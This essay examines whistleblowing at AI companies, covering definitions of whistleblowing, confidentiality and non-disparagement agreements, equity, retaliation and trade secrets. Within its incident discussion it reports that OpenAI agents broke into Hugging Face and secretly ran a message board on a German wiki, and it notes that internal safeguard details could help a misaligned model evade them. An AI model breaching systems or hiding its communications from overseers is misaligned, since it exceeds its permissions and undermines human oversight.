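# Whistleblowing at AI companies: public criticism by former employees and disclosure of confidential information

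## Who the insiders are and how they can speak

Whistleblowing, in the common scholarly sense, is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Journalists who cover AI companies often use the word more loosely. On 9 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called Jacob Coxon an "Anthropic whistleblower", and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) did the same a day later. Both used the term although Coxon, on quitting Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had published an opinion that AI could end humanity. Weeks later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a congressman said this looked like the firing of whistleblowers, while a policy director at LawAI, a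 legal research group, knew of no law that protected such sharing.

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member with access to a company's non-public information. Whistleblowing policies cover different people at different companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI developers by a non-profit that grades them on safety, two companies said their policies protected former employees, research collaborators and suppliers with access to company systems. Another listed only current employees and contractors. Across industries, most whistleblowers are insiders. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists. In at least 90% of them, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault.

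### What insiders know

Anyone can try a released model, but it is much harder to find out how a company built, tested and guarded it, and hardest for models that a company uses only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and none to tell civil society. California has since passed a transparency law for the largest developers, but much of what outsiders can learn still depends on what companies choose to publish.

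Staff at an AI company can know more about a model's test results than the public does. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's evaluations and risk classification, while taking care to withhold anything hazardous or commercially sensitive. That reservation is reasonable, but it means that only staff see the full results, and Microsoft chooses what everyone else sees.

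The gap has been widest, at least recently, over incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The article by Turner, Scorah and Koch is an opinion piece, and Koch founded a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, so it is not a disinterested account. There is little dispute about the delay itself, though. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and said that such incidents called for more transparency,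 according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026). Until outside researchers found the wiki, the public could have learned of it only from people inside OpenAI.

Insiders also know where a company's security is weak. The case for silence is strongest here, because publishing a weakness can help someone exploit it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) generally favours more openness, but warns that details of internal safeguards could help attackers evade them, or help a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

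Outsiders see a company's release decisions but not the arguments that led to them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor according to its own technical paper, as Turner and colleagues point out. Both facts are public, but only an insider can say whether anybody at OpenAI objected and what answer they got.

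Insiders can also report broken commitments. Much of what AI companies have promised about safety is voluntary, and insiders are probably the only route by which the public could learn whether a company keeps its word, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Three of the four companies that answered the relevant question from the Future of Life Institute said their whistleblowing policies covered violations of their own published safety frameworks. The fourth listed only violations of the law, which leaves out broken voluntary promises.

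### What the person says, and to whom

The cases differ in what the speaker says and which person or body hears it. The speaker may offer an opinion, repeat a fact that is already public, or reveal a secret. The grid below follows an invented engineer at an invented AI company who thinks her employer releases its models too soon.

| Recipient | Opinion | Public fact | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | She tells her manager that the release schedule is reckless. | She reminds the board of a promise on the company's website to test every model first. | She shows the board a failed test that managers left out of their report. |
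| Regulator | She writes to a regulator that safety tests should be compulsory. | She sends a list of safety reports that the company published late. | She hands over internal messages about a break-in that the company never reported. |
| Outside evaluator | She tells the evaluator that its tests are too easy. | She points out a contradiction between two published reports. | She sends test logs that the company had not agreed to share. |
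| Press or public | She posts that the whole industry is heading for disaster. | She posts a table of the company's promises and its published record. | She gives a reporter the failed test. |

Everything in the last column is disclosure, because non-public information reaches someone who did not have it. In the bottom row, the opinion and the public fact are public criticism. If the engineer gives the reporter the failed test without permission, that is a leak, whatever her reasons. Confidentiality contracts mostly concern what is said (the columns). In the law on dismissal, who hears it (the rows) also matters a great deal. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI director whom Nolan quotes, says that California generally protects an employee who reports wrongdoing to the government or to her own company, but not one who reports it to the press or to a private group.

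The columns overlap, and what belongs in each can change over time. An OpenAI employee who told a friend about the German wiki in August 2026 would have revealed a secret, but after 5 September it was public news. An opinion can also reveal a secret. If the engineer says she would not let her children near the company's next model, she reveals that a next model exists and that something about it frightened her.

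The people an insider can tell have different powers. A manager can fix the problem or suppress it, and the board can overrule the manager. A regulator or prosecutor can demand documents from an unwilling company, as California's attorney general did with an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. A newspaper can't compel anyone to act, but its coverage can make the problem hard for others to ignore.

Outside evaluators don't fit neatly into the grid. An evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, has the technical skill to read logs that most officials wouldn't understand, but it sees only what the company lets it see. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, six days of access after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator may therefore be allowed to read some documents and not others, and an employee who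 talks to it has to know which. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees under confidentiality agreements might keep quiet for fear of breaching them, and recommends that managers spell out exactly what staff may tell a reviewer.

People often try more than one channel. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. AIWI, a group founded by Koch that supports insiders at AI companies, found that whistleblowers in six technology cases where their names are public also used internal channels before external ones. Both sets include only cases that became known. When a manager fixes the problem after an internal report, nobody outside hears about it, so these figures don't show how often an internal report is enough. They are still evidence against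 the idea that whistleblowers go straight to a reporter.

Staff also need to know about an internal channel and trust it. *Call on AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former insiders at leading AI companies, which suggest that many do not. One insider said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable.

### What holds an insider back

Most of the pressure on insiders comes from ordinary features of American employment, which matter more at companies whose shares are very valuable.

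**Employment at will** is the default rule in every US state except Montana. Either side may end the job at any time, without notice or explanation, but the employer may not dismiss someone for a reason the law forbids, such as race or a protected disclosure (one for which the law protects the speaker). Outside those exceptions, unfairness alone does not give an employee fired for speaking a legal claim. Most OpenAI staff work on these terms, according to Transformer.

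A **non-disclosure agreement** is a contract that forbids sharing specified information. A **non-disparagement clause** forbids negative statements about the company, even true ones based on public facts. Companies sometimes put both in the same document. An engineer who has signed only a non-disclosure agreement may call her employer reckless if she relies on public information. If she has signed only a non-disparagement clause, that criticism would break the contract, but revealing confidential information that reflects well on the company would not. OpenAI distinguished between the two when it answered the Future of Life Institute. It said it had confidentiality clauses that could affect some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators, and that it had no non-disparagement clauses except where a person and the company had agreed not to disparage each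 other.

**Equity** is a share in the company, or a right to acquire one, and at AI companies it can be worth far more than a salary. Shares usually **vest**, or become the employee's own, only after she has worked there for a set time, and if she leaves earlier, she loses any that have not vested. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and he told Mills that shares there vest only after six. Vesting therefore gives a worried employee a reason to stay, and to stay on good terms with the company, until more of her shares vest. Even vested shares are not always safe, because a contract may let the company cancel them or stop their owner from selling. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to promise never to punish critics in these ways.

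In **arbitration**, a private arbitrator paid by the parties decides a dispute instead of a public court. There is no jury, the hearing is usually closed, and the loser has few grounds for appeal. Many employees agree to arbitration in the contract they sign when they join. A company may prefer it because it is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but it also keeps the evidence from the public. Companies can also use it to restrict what former employees say. According to Transformer, Meta relied on an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

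**Retaliation** means punishing someone for speaking. Besides dismissal, the Future of Life Institute's survey lists demotion, bad performance reviews, lower pay, exclusion from meetings, harassment, lawsuits and blacklisting within the industry. Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, between 57% and 67% suffered some form of retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), 20–30% were unjustly dismissed, and at least four received death threats. These percentages are a poor guide to the risk for an engineer who emails her compliance department, because severe retaliation attracts more attention and famous cases may well be harsher than ordinary ones.

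The hard part of a retaliation claim is usually establishing the motive. Both sides may agree that the company dismissed someone but disagree about why. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Chan reported that OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, while one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's interests. Under employment at will, the outcome can depend heavily on which account a court believes.

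### Which duties end with the job

An employee has to follow instructions, use the company's procedures and avoid working against her employer. Those particular duties end when she leaves, and so does the threat of dismissal.

Non-disclosure agreements usually say that they continue after the job ends, because the company still has reason to keep its information secret when an employee leaves. Trade-secret law can also bind a former employee, even after a contract has run out. It covers information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An arbitration clause often continues to apply too, for disputes that arose from the job.

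Leaving can even create new duties, because a company may offer a departing employee money, or threaten to withhold equity, to get her to sign a further agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign one that contained a non-disparagement clause. He risked losing vested equity that the press put at about $1.7 to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. "I didn't take on any additional obligations when I left," he said. He could criticise OpenAI in public, though the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

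Leaving a company makes it harder to warn others about it. A former employee can no longer check a document or ask a colleague whether the problem is still there, and what she knows about a fast-moving company goes out of date within months. She also loses some internal channels; one company told the Future of Life Institute that only current staff can take a concern to their human-resources representative. At least 77% of the insiders in the cases that Beri and Baker collected reported while still employed.

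## What makes someone a whistleblower

Under most definitions, whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing, whether or not it is illegal. Scholars disagree about much of the rest. The disputed points Hersh lists in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* include whether the person must belong to the organisation, whether motive matters, and whether the report has to go outside the organisation without permission. According to *The Birth of an Action Repertoire*, the concept took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, as people came to trust authority less and to think differently about loyalty.

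### The main definitions

Social scientists most often use the definition of whistleblowing from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* defines it as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organisations that may be able to do something about it. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Near and Miceli consider a practice legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms used to make employees buy the firm's products, and the practice became illegitimate once employees refused to accept it. An employee can blow the whistle on something she thinks her company has no right to do, but if she just dislikes how it does something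 it has the right to do, she is making a suggestion. Near and Miceli also assume that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who discovers a fraud and ends it doesn't count.

In *Whistleblowing* (1999), Peter Jubb argues for a much narrower definition. He calls whistleblowing a "dissenting act of public accusation against an organisation" that requires disloyalty to it. He describes the whistleblower's conflict of loyalties in terms of confidentiality and the organisation's property rights over its information. She must freely choose to disclose the information to someone outside the organisation, but her motive is irrelevant.

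In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She identifies three elements of whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. The whistleblower openly disagrees with her superiors or most of her colleagues, acts against her own organisation, and holds particular people responsible for a wrong. A scientist at a rival company could dissent and accuse in the same way without breaching any loyalty.

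More recent philosophers define whistleblowing in different ways. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing* (2017), define whistleblowers partly by their purpose, as people who disclose information in order to reveal professional misconduct, or violations of democratic procedure, that endanger the public interest. They are mostly interested in state secrets, where the disclosure also breaks a non-disclosure clause. Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), start from the idea of a member of an organisation exposing corruption, fraud or general abuse of power within it. They think this can be an extraordinary act of conscience or an ordinary duty through which an organisation corrects its own mistakes. If they are right, a company could make whistleblowing part of its routine, and an employee who followed that routine would be a whistleblower without betraying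 anyone, which Jubb's definition does not allow.

The table sets out which conditions each account makes necessary. "Open" means that the definition leaves the point unsettled.

| Condition | Near and Miceli | Jubb | Bok | Kumar and Santoro | Ceva and Bocchiola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider status | Required; former members count | Not strictly required | Required | Usual, but third parties can count | Required |
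| Non-public information | Open | Required | Open | Required for state secrets | Open |
| Wrongdoing | Illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices | Grounds for a public accusation | Neglect or abuse that threatens the public interest | Misconduct or breaches of procedure that endanger the public interest | Corruption, fraud or abuse of power |
| Recipient able to act | Required, inside or outside | Must be outside | Open | An audience for whom the information is relevant | Open |
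| Intent | Open | Irrelevant | To draw attention to the wrong | To reveal the wrong | Open |
| Lack of authorisation | Not required | Required | Required, as breach of loyalty | Required for state secrets | Not required |

Wrongdoing is the only condition that all five accounts share, and even there they differ about what qualifies.

### Hard cases

A doctor might notice that an AI company's model, which her hospital uses for medical advice, recommends dangerous doses, and report this to a regulator. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* would count her as a whistleblower, on the ground that customers, suppliers and outside auditors see wrongdoing too. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide for US government employees, treats this broader use of the word as colloquial, though it grants that outsiders are often vital to exposing misconduct. There is good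 reason for the narrower use, since the doctor promised the company nothing and it cannot dismiss her.

Formal employment is too strict a test, though. As the philosopher Eric Boot points out, Edward Snowden, who revealed secret US surveillance programmes in 2013, worked for a contractor, not the government. Kumar and Santoro go further and count third parties such as WikiLeaks, and they read Jubb as allowing for people who don't belong to the organisation at all. A more sensible test seems to be whether someone's work gave them access to the information. This would include contractors and auditors but not the doctor.

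A researcher at the company might warn a regulator that its models will kill people within five years, though nobody has died yet. Some definitions allow for warnings of future harm. *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* includes a European definition that covers information on "a threat or harm to the public interest", and Kumar and Santoro include potential dangers. Whether she counts as a whistleblower depends largely on the basis for her warning. If the company's own staff forecast the deaths and managers shelved the forecast, she is reporting neglect that has already happened. If she inferred the prediction from general facts about AI, it is hard to say whom she accuses, and of what. The further off the danger is, the harder it is to satisfy Bok's element of accusation. Taken alone, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could end humanity has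 this problem.

The US federal government makes a similar distinction. According to Twin Cities Business' *What Makes Someone Blow the Whistle?*, the government's reporting tool is not for "personal grievances, policy disputes, or management disagreements". A disagreement over whether anyone should build such powerful models looks like a policy dispute.

Whether reporting a lawful danger counts as whistleblowing can depend on the definition. A tester might report that a model readily explains how to make a poison and that the company released it anyway, in a country where no law forbids this. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International would include her report, because its definition, as set out in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, covers hazardous activities as well as corrupt and illegal ones. Her report fits Ceva and Bocchiola's list of corruption, fraud and abuse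 of power less well, since the company may have acted openly and in good faith.

Near and Miceli's definition can include the tester because it lets the whistleblower judge what is illegitimate. If she sincerely believes that her company has no right to release the model, she meets the wrongdoing condition. But so does an employee who believes that no company has the right to build advanced AI, and who therefore sees everything the company does as wrongdoing. At companies where some of the staff believe this, the wrongdoing condition can't separate whistleblowers from critics. Another condition is needed, and the obvious candidate is the disclosure of non-public information.

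Suppose next that the tester tells only her manager. Jubb would not count her as a whistleblower, because she has told nobody outside the organization. Near and Miceli found that other scholars disagreed on this point. Some counted only reports to outsiders, while others also counted internal reports made to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli's own definition requires only that the report go to someone who may be able to act, and a manager often can. They also saw no evidence that reporting within the chain of command worked differently from other reporting. Any such report shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it, and that alone may be threatening.

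The wider definition has a practical advantage. Suppose the manager has the tester dismissed the next morning. It counts her as a whistleblower, whereas Jubb's definition would do so only if she had rung a newspaper first. The disadvantage of the wider definition is that it also covers very ordinary conversations, such as a tester reporting a failed test at the weekly meeting, which is part of her job.

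Many safety staff at AI companies have jobs like hers, which also makes it difficult to require that a whistleblower lack authorisation. Near and Miceli include people whose role requires them to report. They mention an auditor at the US Defense Department who had full authority to report a contractor's prices for aircraft parts, and who alleged that his superiors transferred him against his will after he did. Jubb's requirement of a free choice seems to exclude him, which counts against Jubb's definition if a definition is supposed to identify people who take a risk by reporting wrongdoing.

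Finally, suppose the tester reports to a government agency that pays a reward. She would not count as a whistleblower under *BocEthic* (2023), the whistleblowing procedure of the French engineering company Boccard, which requires people to report in good faith and "without direct financial compensation". For Jubb the money makes no difference. Kumar and Santoro propose the harm test, which a disclosure passes if the harm the whistleblower expects to suffer outweighs the advantage she expects to gain. Say she sees a 40% chance of losing $500,000 in pay and shares, an expected loss of $200,000. If she also sees a 10% chance of a $1 million reward, her expected gain is $100,000 and the disclosure passes. With a $5 million reward, her expected gain would be $500,000 and the disclosure would fail.

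Her evidence and the danger to the public are the same either way. Oddly, more whistleblowers also fail the test when the law protects them better from harm. Kumar and Santoro offer it as one part of a moral justification, not as a definition, and they admit that a person who acts purely for gain may still help to bring criminals to justice. They also cite Frederick Elliston, an earlier writer on anonymous whistleblowing, who argued that investigators can check an accusation without knowing the motive behind it. That seems a good reason to leave motive out of the definition.

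### Does a whistleblower need a secret?

An engineer posts a table that sets her company's published safety promises beside its published record, and the table shows that the company broke three of them. She is an insider, she reports wrongdoing, and some of her readers can act on it. Everything in the table was on the company's website. The case against calling her a whistleblower goes like this:

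1. Whistleblowing is a kind of disclosure.
2. To disclose something to people is to give them information that they did not have.
3. People already have information that is public, or can get it without the insider's help.
4. So an insider who only repeats public facts discloses nothing, and she is not a whistleblower.

Some scholars define whistleblowing as the disclosure of non-public information. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* reproduces one such definition, the "voluntary release of non-public information, as a moral protest". Jubb reaches the same requirement by way of loyalty, since an employee who reveals nothing confidential doesn't face the kind of conflict he describes. The requirement that a whistleblower be an insider also supports this view, because definitions single out insiders largely for knowing things that others don't. If public facts were enough, any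 patient reader of the company's website could have compiled the same facts, and it would be hard to see why a whistleblower had to be an employee.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because information can be public without anyone having noticed it. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, in *The Sound of Silence*, quotes the business writer Margaret Heffernan, who said that the biggest catastrophes "rarely come from information that is secret or hidden", but from freely available information that people prefer not to see. A regulator who has never opened the company's 200-page report does not know what is on page 140, and an engineer who points to that page may do more good than one who leaks a memo. This is a strong argument for listening to critics who reveal no secrets, but a weaker one for calling them whistleblowers, because a journalist or a student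 could have pointed to the same page.

UT Arlington's *What is "whistle blowing"*, a set of teaching slides, quotes a definition on which whistleblowers sound an alarm based on "their expertise or inside knowledge". An engineer at an AI company who used only expertise to explain why its published test scores are alarming would therefore qualify. So would a professor with the same expertise, because the definition states only that whistleblowers often work in the organisation.

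A better objection comes from cases where an insider confirms what outsiders already suspect. Suppose outside researchers suspect that a company skipped its safety tests before a launch. Every newspaper has reported the suspicion, and the company denies it. Then an engineer from the test team says publicly that it is true. She seems to have revealed no secret, since the claim was already public, yet she looks like a clear example of a whistleblower.

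She has certainly changed what people have reason to believe. Take a reader who gave the suspicion a 30% chance of being true. He thinks that an engineer in her position would speak up with a probability of 50% if it were true, and of 5% if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81.

His confidence should rise from 30% to 81%. It should not change when a blogger repeats the rumour, because the blogger is about as likely to do so whether or not it is true.

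A defender of the argument can reply that the engineer did reveal something non-public, because people knew the claim but not that someone who was there vouched for it. This is one reason organisations refuse to "confirm or deny" reports. The reply seems right, but it weakens the condition. A whistleblower then needs only to provide evidence that other people lacked, and confirming an existing allegation can be enough.

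The weaker condition still excludes the engineer with her table. It also excludes a colleague in marketing who never saw the tests but announces that she believes the rumour too. Readers may take her for a second witness, but she knows no more than they do. She would break Kumar and Santoro's rule against disclosing information without adequate evidence.

The difficult cases fall between public criticism and whistleblowing. When a senior researcher resigns and says only that he is frightened, listeners will reasonably wonder what he has seen, and his fear is some evidence about it. But they can't identify or check the specific fact behind his fear, and a regulator would not know what to ask for. His statement is therefore much closer to public criticism.

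### What depends on the label

Statutes define whistleblowing for their own purposes, so a court may not consider someone a whistleblower even if a philosopher would. In Great Britain, workers are entitled to protection from dismissal for a disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and shows wrongdoing, according to the UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that employees who report securities violations only internally are not whistleblowers under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025), in *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, think the court read the statute accurately. Those employees therefore lack the Act's protection from retaliation, even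 if Near and Miceli would call them whistleblowers.

The label also brings public credit. Felix (2019) notes that *Time* magazine chose three American whistleblowers as its persons of the year in 2002. Sweden named a law after Sarah Wägnert, who exposed poor elderly care in Solna, and she received an honorary doctorate. Felix adds that famous cases are a tiny share of whistleblowing and can give a distorted picture of it.

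Some of this credit comes from the word itself, which implies that there was something to expose. A headline about an "Anthropic whistleblower" implies that Anthropic did something wrong before readers learn what it was or whether anyone has checked. The congressman who said that OpenAI's dismissals looked like the firing of whistleblowers gave the researchers the same credit. A company that calls the same people leakers implies that they are the ones who did something wrong.

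The label also carries a suspicion of disloyalty. According to EBSCO's overview of the research, employers typically call whistleblowers disloyal and have an interest in maintaining that image, and colleagues often join in. Jubb and Bok both make disloyalty part of the concept. On that view, every whistleblower betrays someone and so has something to justify. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that people often see whistleblowing as needing justification, which suggests that they think it wrong unless there is a good reason for it.

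Other philosophers reject the premise. According to Oxford University Press's summary for students, Ronald Duska argues that nobody can owe loyalty to a company, because a company is not the sort of thing that loyalty applies to. Kumar and Santoro cite Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers, who hold that whistleblowing is compatible with loyalty to a company's stated vision and objectives. On that view, an employee who reveals that her AI company has broken a published safety commitment can say, with some justice, that her managers were the disloyal ones. A definition that leaves out loyalty, as Near and Miceli's does, keeps this question open.

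### Leaking, civil disobedience and resignation

People mix up whistleblowing and leaking partly because writers distinguish them differently. The political theorist Rahul Sagar distinguishes them by openness. In *Reviewing politics* (2013), a New Statesman review of his book on state secrecy, whistleblowing is the public version of leaking, and leakers stay anonymous. But Near and Miceli count anonymous sources as whistleblowers, such as Deep Throat in the Watergate scandal, and Brian Martin, who writes about the suppression of dissent, treats anonymous whistleblowing as leaking in the public interest. Allison Stanger, who wrote a history of American whistleblowers, distinguishes them by content. She told NHPR, a public radio station, that "all whistleblowers are leakers, but not all leakers are whistleblowers".

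Stanger is right that not all leakers are whistleblowers. An engineer who sends a reporter her company's product plans has leaked but hasn't exposed any wrongdoing. The claim that all whistleblowers are leakers is true only if whistleblowing excludes reports made inside the company, or to a regulator where the law allows it. Someone can also be both, such as an engineer who anonymously sends a reporter the results of a failed test that her managers hid.

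Spies are harder to distinguish from whistleblowers. Kumar and Santoro concede that a good spy also passes on information that is true, relevant and well supported. They separate the two by intention, because the spy knowingly informs an enemy. For companies, the recipient may be enough to tell them apart. A competitor that receives stolen test results can't correct the wrongdoing they show and has no reason to try.

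Civil disobedience usually means openly breaking a law, for reasons of conscience, to change a law or policy. Near and Miceli call whistleblowing "somewhat analogous" to it, and several philosophers have defended Snowden as a civil disobedient. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, note that writers who treat whistleblowing as an individual's last resort often borrow their arguments from the civil disobedience tradition. But a tester who reports a danger to a regulator through a legal channel is blowing the whistle without breaking any law, and protesters who illegally block the gate of a data centre are not whistleblowers, because they disclose nothing.

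In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, for example by resigning, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. Drawing on other researchers, they also distinguish direct voice, an appeal within the organisation, from indirect voice, an appeal to someone outside, and warn that the two may work differently and have different outcomes.

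An employee who resigns quietly uses exit alone. Her managers may guess why she left, but outsiders learn nothing, and the company loses someone who might have objected next time. An employee who resigns in protest combines exit with voice by leaving and saying why. This is public criticism if her reasons are opinions or facts that are already public. She is a whistleblower if she also shows the public a failed test that the company hid, whether or not she resigns.

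Resigning makes a protest more convincing, since people rarely give up a well-paid job for a view they don't hold. If Coxon gave up unvested shares, as he says, that is good evidence that he meant his warning, though it is not evidence that Anthropic did anything wrong.

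## What counts as confidential information

Some of what an employee knows when she leaves an AI company is confidential, because it is a trade secret or just because she promised in a contract to keep it to herself. She may use or repeat the rest, because it is her own skill and general knowledge or because it is already public.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Under US federal law a trade secret can be almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information. The statute, in the text that GovInfo publishes for the US government, lists plans, formulas, methods, code and compilations among its examples, whether or not anyone has written them down. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, divides the definition into three elements:

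1. The information is actually secret. Other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

A training method is not a trade secret if the company has published it, and may not be one if the company left it in a folder open to visitors. An office seating plan probably doesn't qualify either, however closely the company guards it, because keeping it secret has little commercial value. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, easily qualify, as do proprietary training methods, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. A former employee may not disclose or use a trade secret without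 permission for as long as it stays secret, even if she copied nothing and only remembers it.

A confidentiality agreement can cover much more than trade secrets. A company can ask its staff to keep quiet about who argued with whom at a meeting, or how long a test took, even if no rival would pay to know. What a former employee may say then depends on the agreement's wording, including how long the promise lasts. A company that sues for breach of contract also does not have to prove that the information has economic value. This may be why the first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, was for breach of his confidentiality agreement, although the case is better known as a trade secrets case.

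General skill and knowledge belong to the employee. An engineer who has spent three years fixing failed training runs learns to spot failures quickly, and she may use that skill at a rival company. In practice, general knowledge is hard to separate from confidential information. She may remember that a certain setting tends to make large models unstable, which most people in the field know, and also the exact value her company found after $10 million of experiments, which may be a trade secret.

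In some US states, a company can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California's courts reject this argument because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors. In California, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using one.

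Anyone may repeat public information, including current and former employees. A former employee has to be a little more careful than an outsider, though, because her contract may forbid her to confirm a rumour.

### From "reckless" to the internal report

A fictional former employee of an AI company knows that managers cut the main safety test for its newest model from six weeks to one. The company has published neither figure. She signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all non-public information about the business, but no non-disparagement clause, so she can criticize the company without breaking a promise if she reveals none of that information.

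| What she says or does | Is it probably a breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The company is reckless." | No | It is an opinion that anybody could hold. |
| "I left because I stopped trusting its safety work." | Probably not | She reports her own state of mind, though listeners will wonder what she saw. |
| "Testing is rushed." | Unclear | It is a judgement, but it implies something about an internal schedule. |
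| "Testing used to take much longer." | Unclear, leaning towards yes | She reveals a change that outsiders didn't know about, without figures. |
| "The last test took one week." | Probably yes | It is a precise, non-public fact. |
| "Managers cut the test from six weeks to one, and the test team objected." | Almost certainly | She adds a management decision and an internal argument. |
| She publishes the internal report on the test. | Yes | She hands over the whole document, which may contain trade secrets such as the test methods. |

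The middle of the scale is unclear because a vague statement from an insider can carry a lot of information. Suppose outsiders think the test took between one and six whole weeks and have no idea which. If they take "rushed" to mean two weeks or less, her remark rules out four of the six possibilities. "The last test took one week" would rule out only one more, so by that measure the vague remark reveals most of what the exact figure would.

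But "rushed" can mean many things. An engineer who wanted twelve weeks for a test might call six weeks rushed, so a listener who bears this in mind learns much less from the word. The company would also struggle to show which information she had revealed.

A narrower contract than hers might settle the matter, since an agreement that lists only test results and product plans may not cover the length of a test. It also matters what the company has published. If it announced that it finished training the model on 1 May and released it on 10 May, anyone can work out that the test of the finished model took at most nine days. "Testing is rushed" is then fair comment on two public dates, and she would be wise to cite them. She may still have trouble showing that she worked out the length of the test from those dates rather than remembering it from her job.

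### Harmless pieces and embarrassing facts

Statements also need to be judged together, because they can jointly reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose she says on a podcast that the safety test now takes a week. A month later she posts that the company always releases a model the day after its test ends. Then a former colleague mentions at a conference that the test team starts work on a new model on Monday 6 July. A rival can now work out that the model will come out on Monday 13 July.

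The statute's list of possible trade secrets includes compilations, so a company can argue that a collection of facts is a trade secret even if each fact is harmless. That argument works best for a collection the company made itself, such as a table of the dates of all its tests. It is much less clear that the argument makes a speaker responsible for what a stranger later pieces together from several people's remarks. The question is easier under her contract, because the length of the test and the release routine were non-public when she mentioned them.

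Courts ask companies for more than the argument that a fact might help someone piece together a secret. If that argument always won, insiders could not safely mention anything they knew, because it might apply to almost any fact. A growing number of courts require a company that alleges misappropriation to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity", according to Beck Reed Riden, whose article also cites two legal scholars on the tendency to claim too much as a trade secret in AI.

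xAI met a similar difficulty when it challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It argued that information about its datasets was a trade secret, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continued. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, he complained of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The ruling was preliminary, so it leaves open whether some more specific fact about a dataset could qualify.

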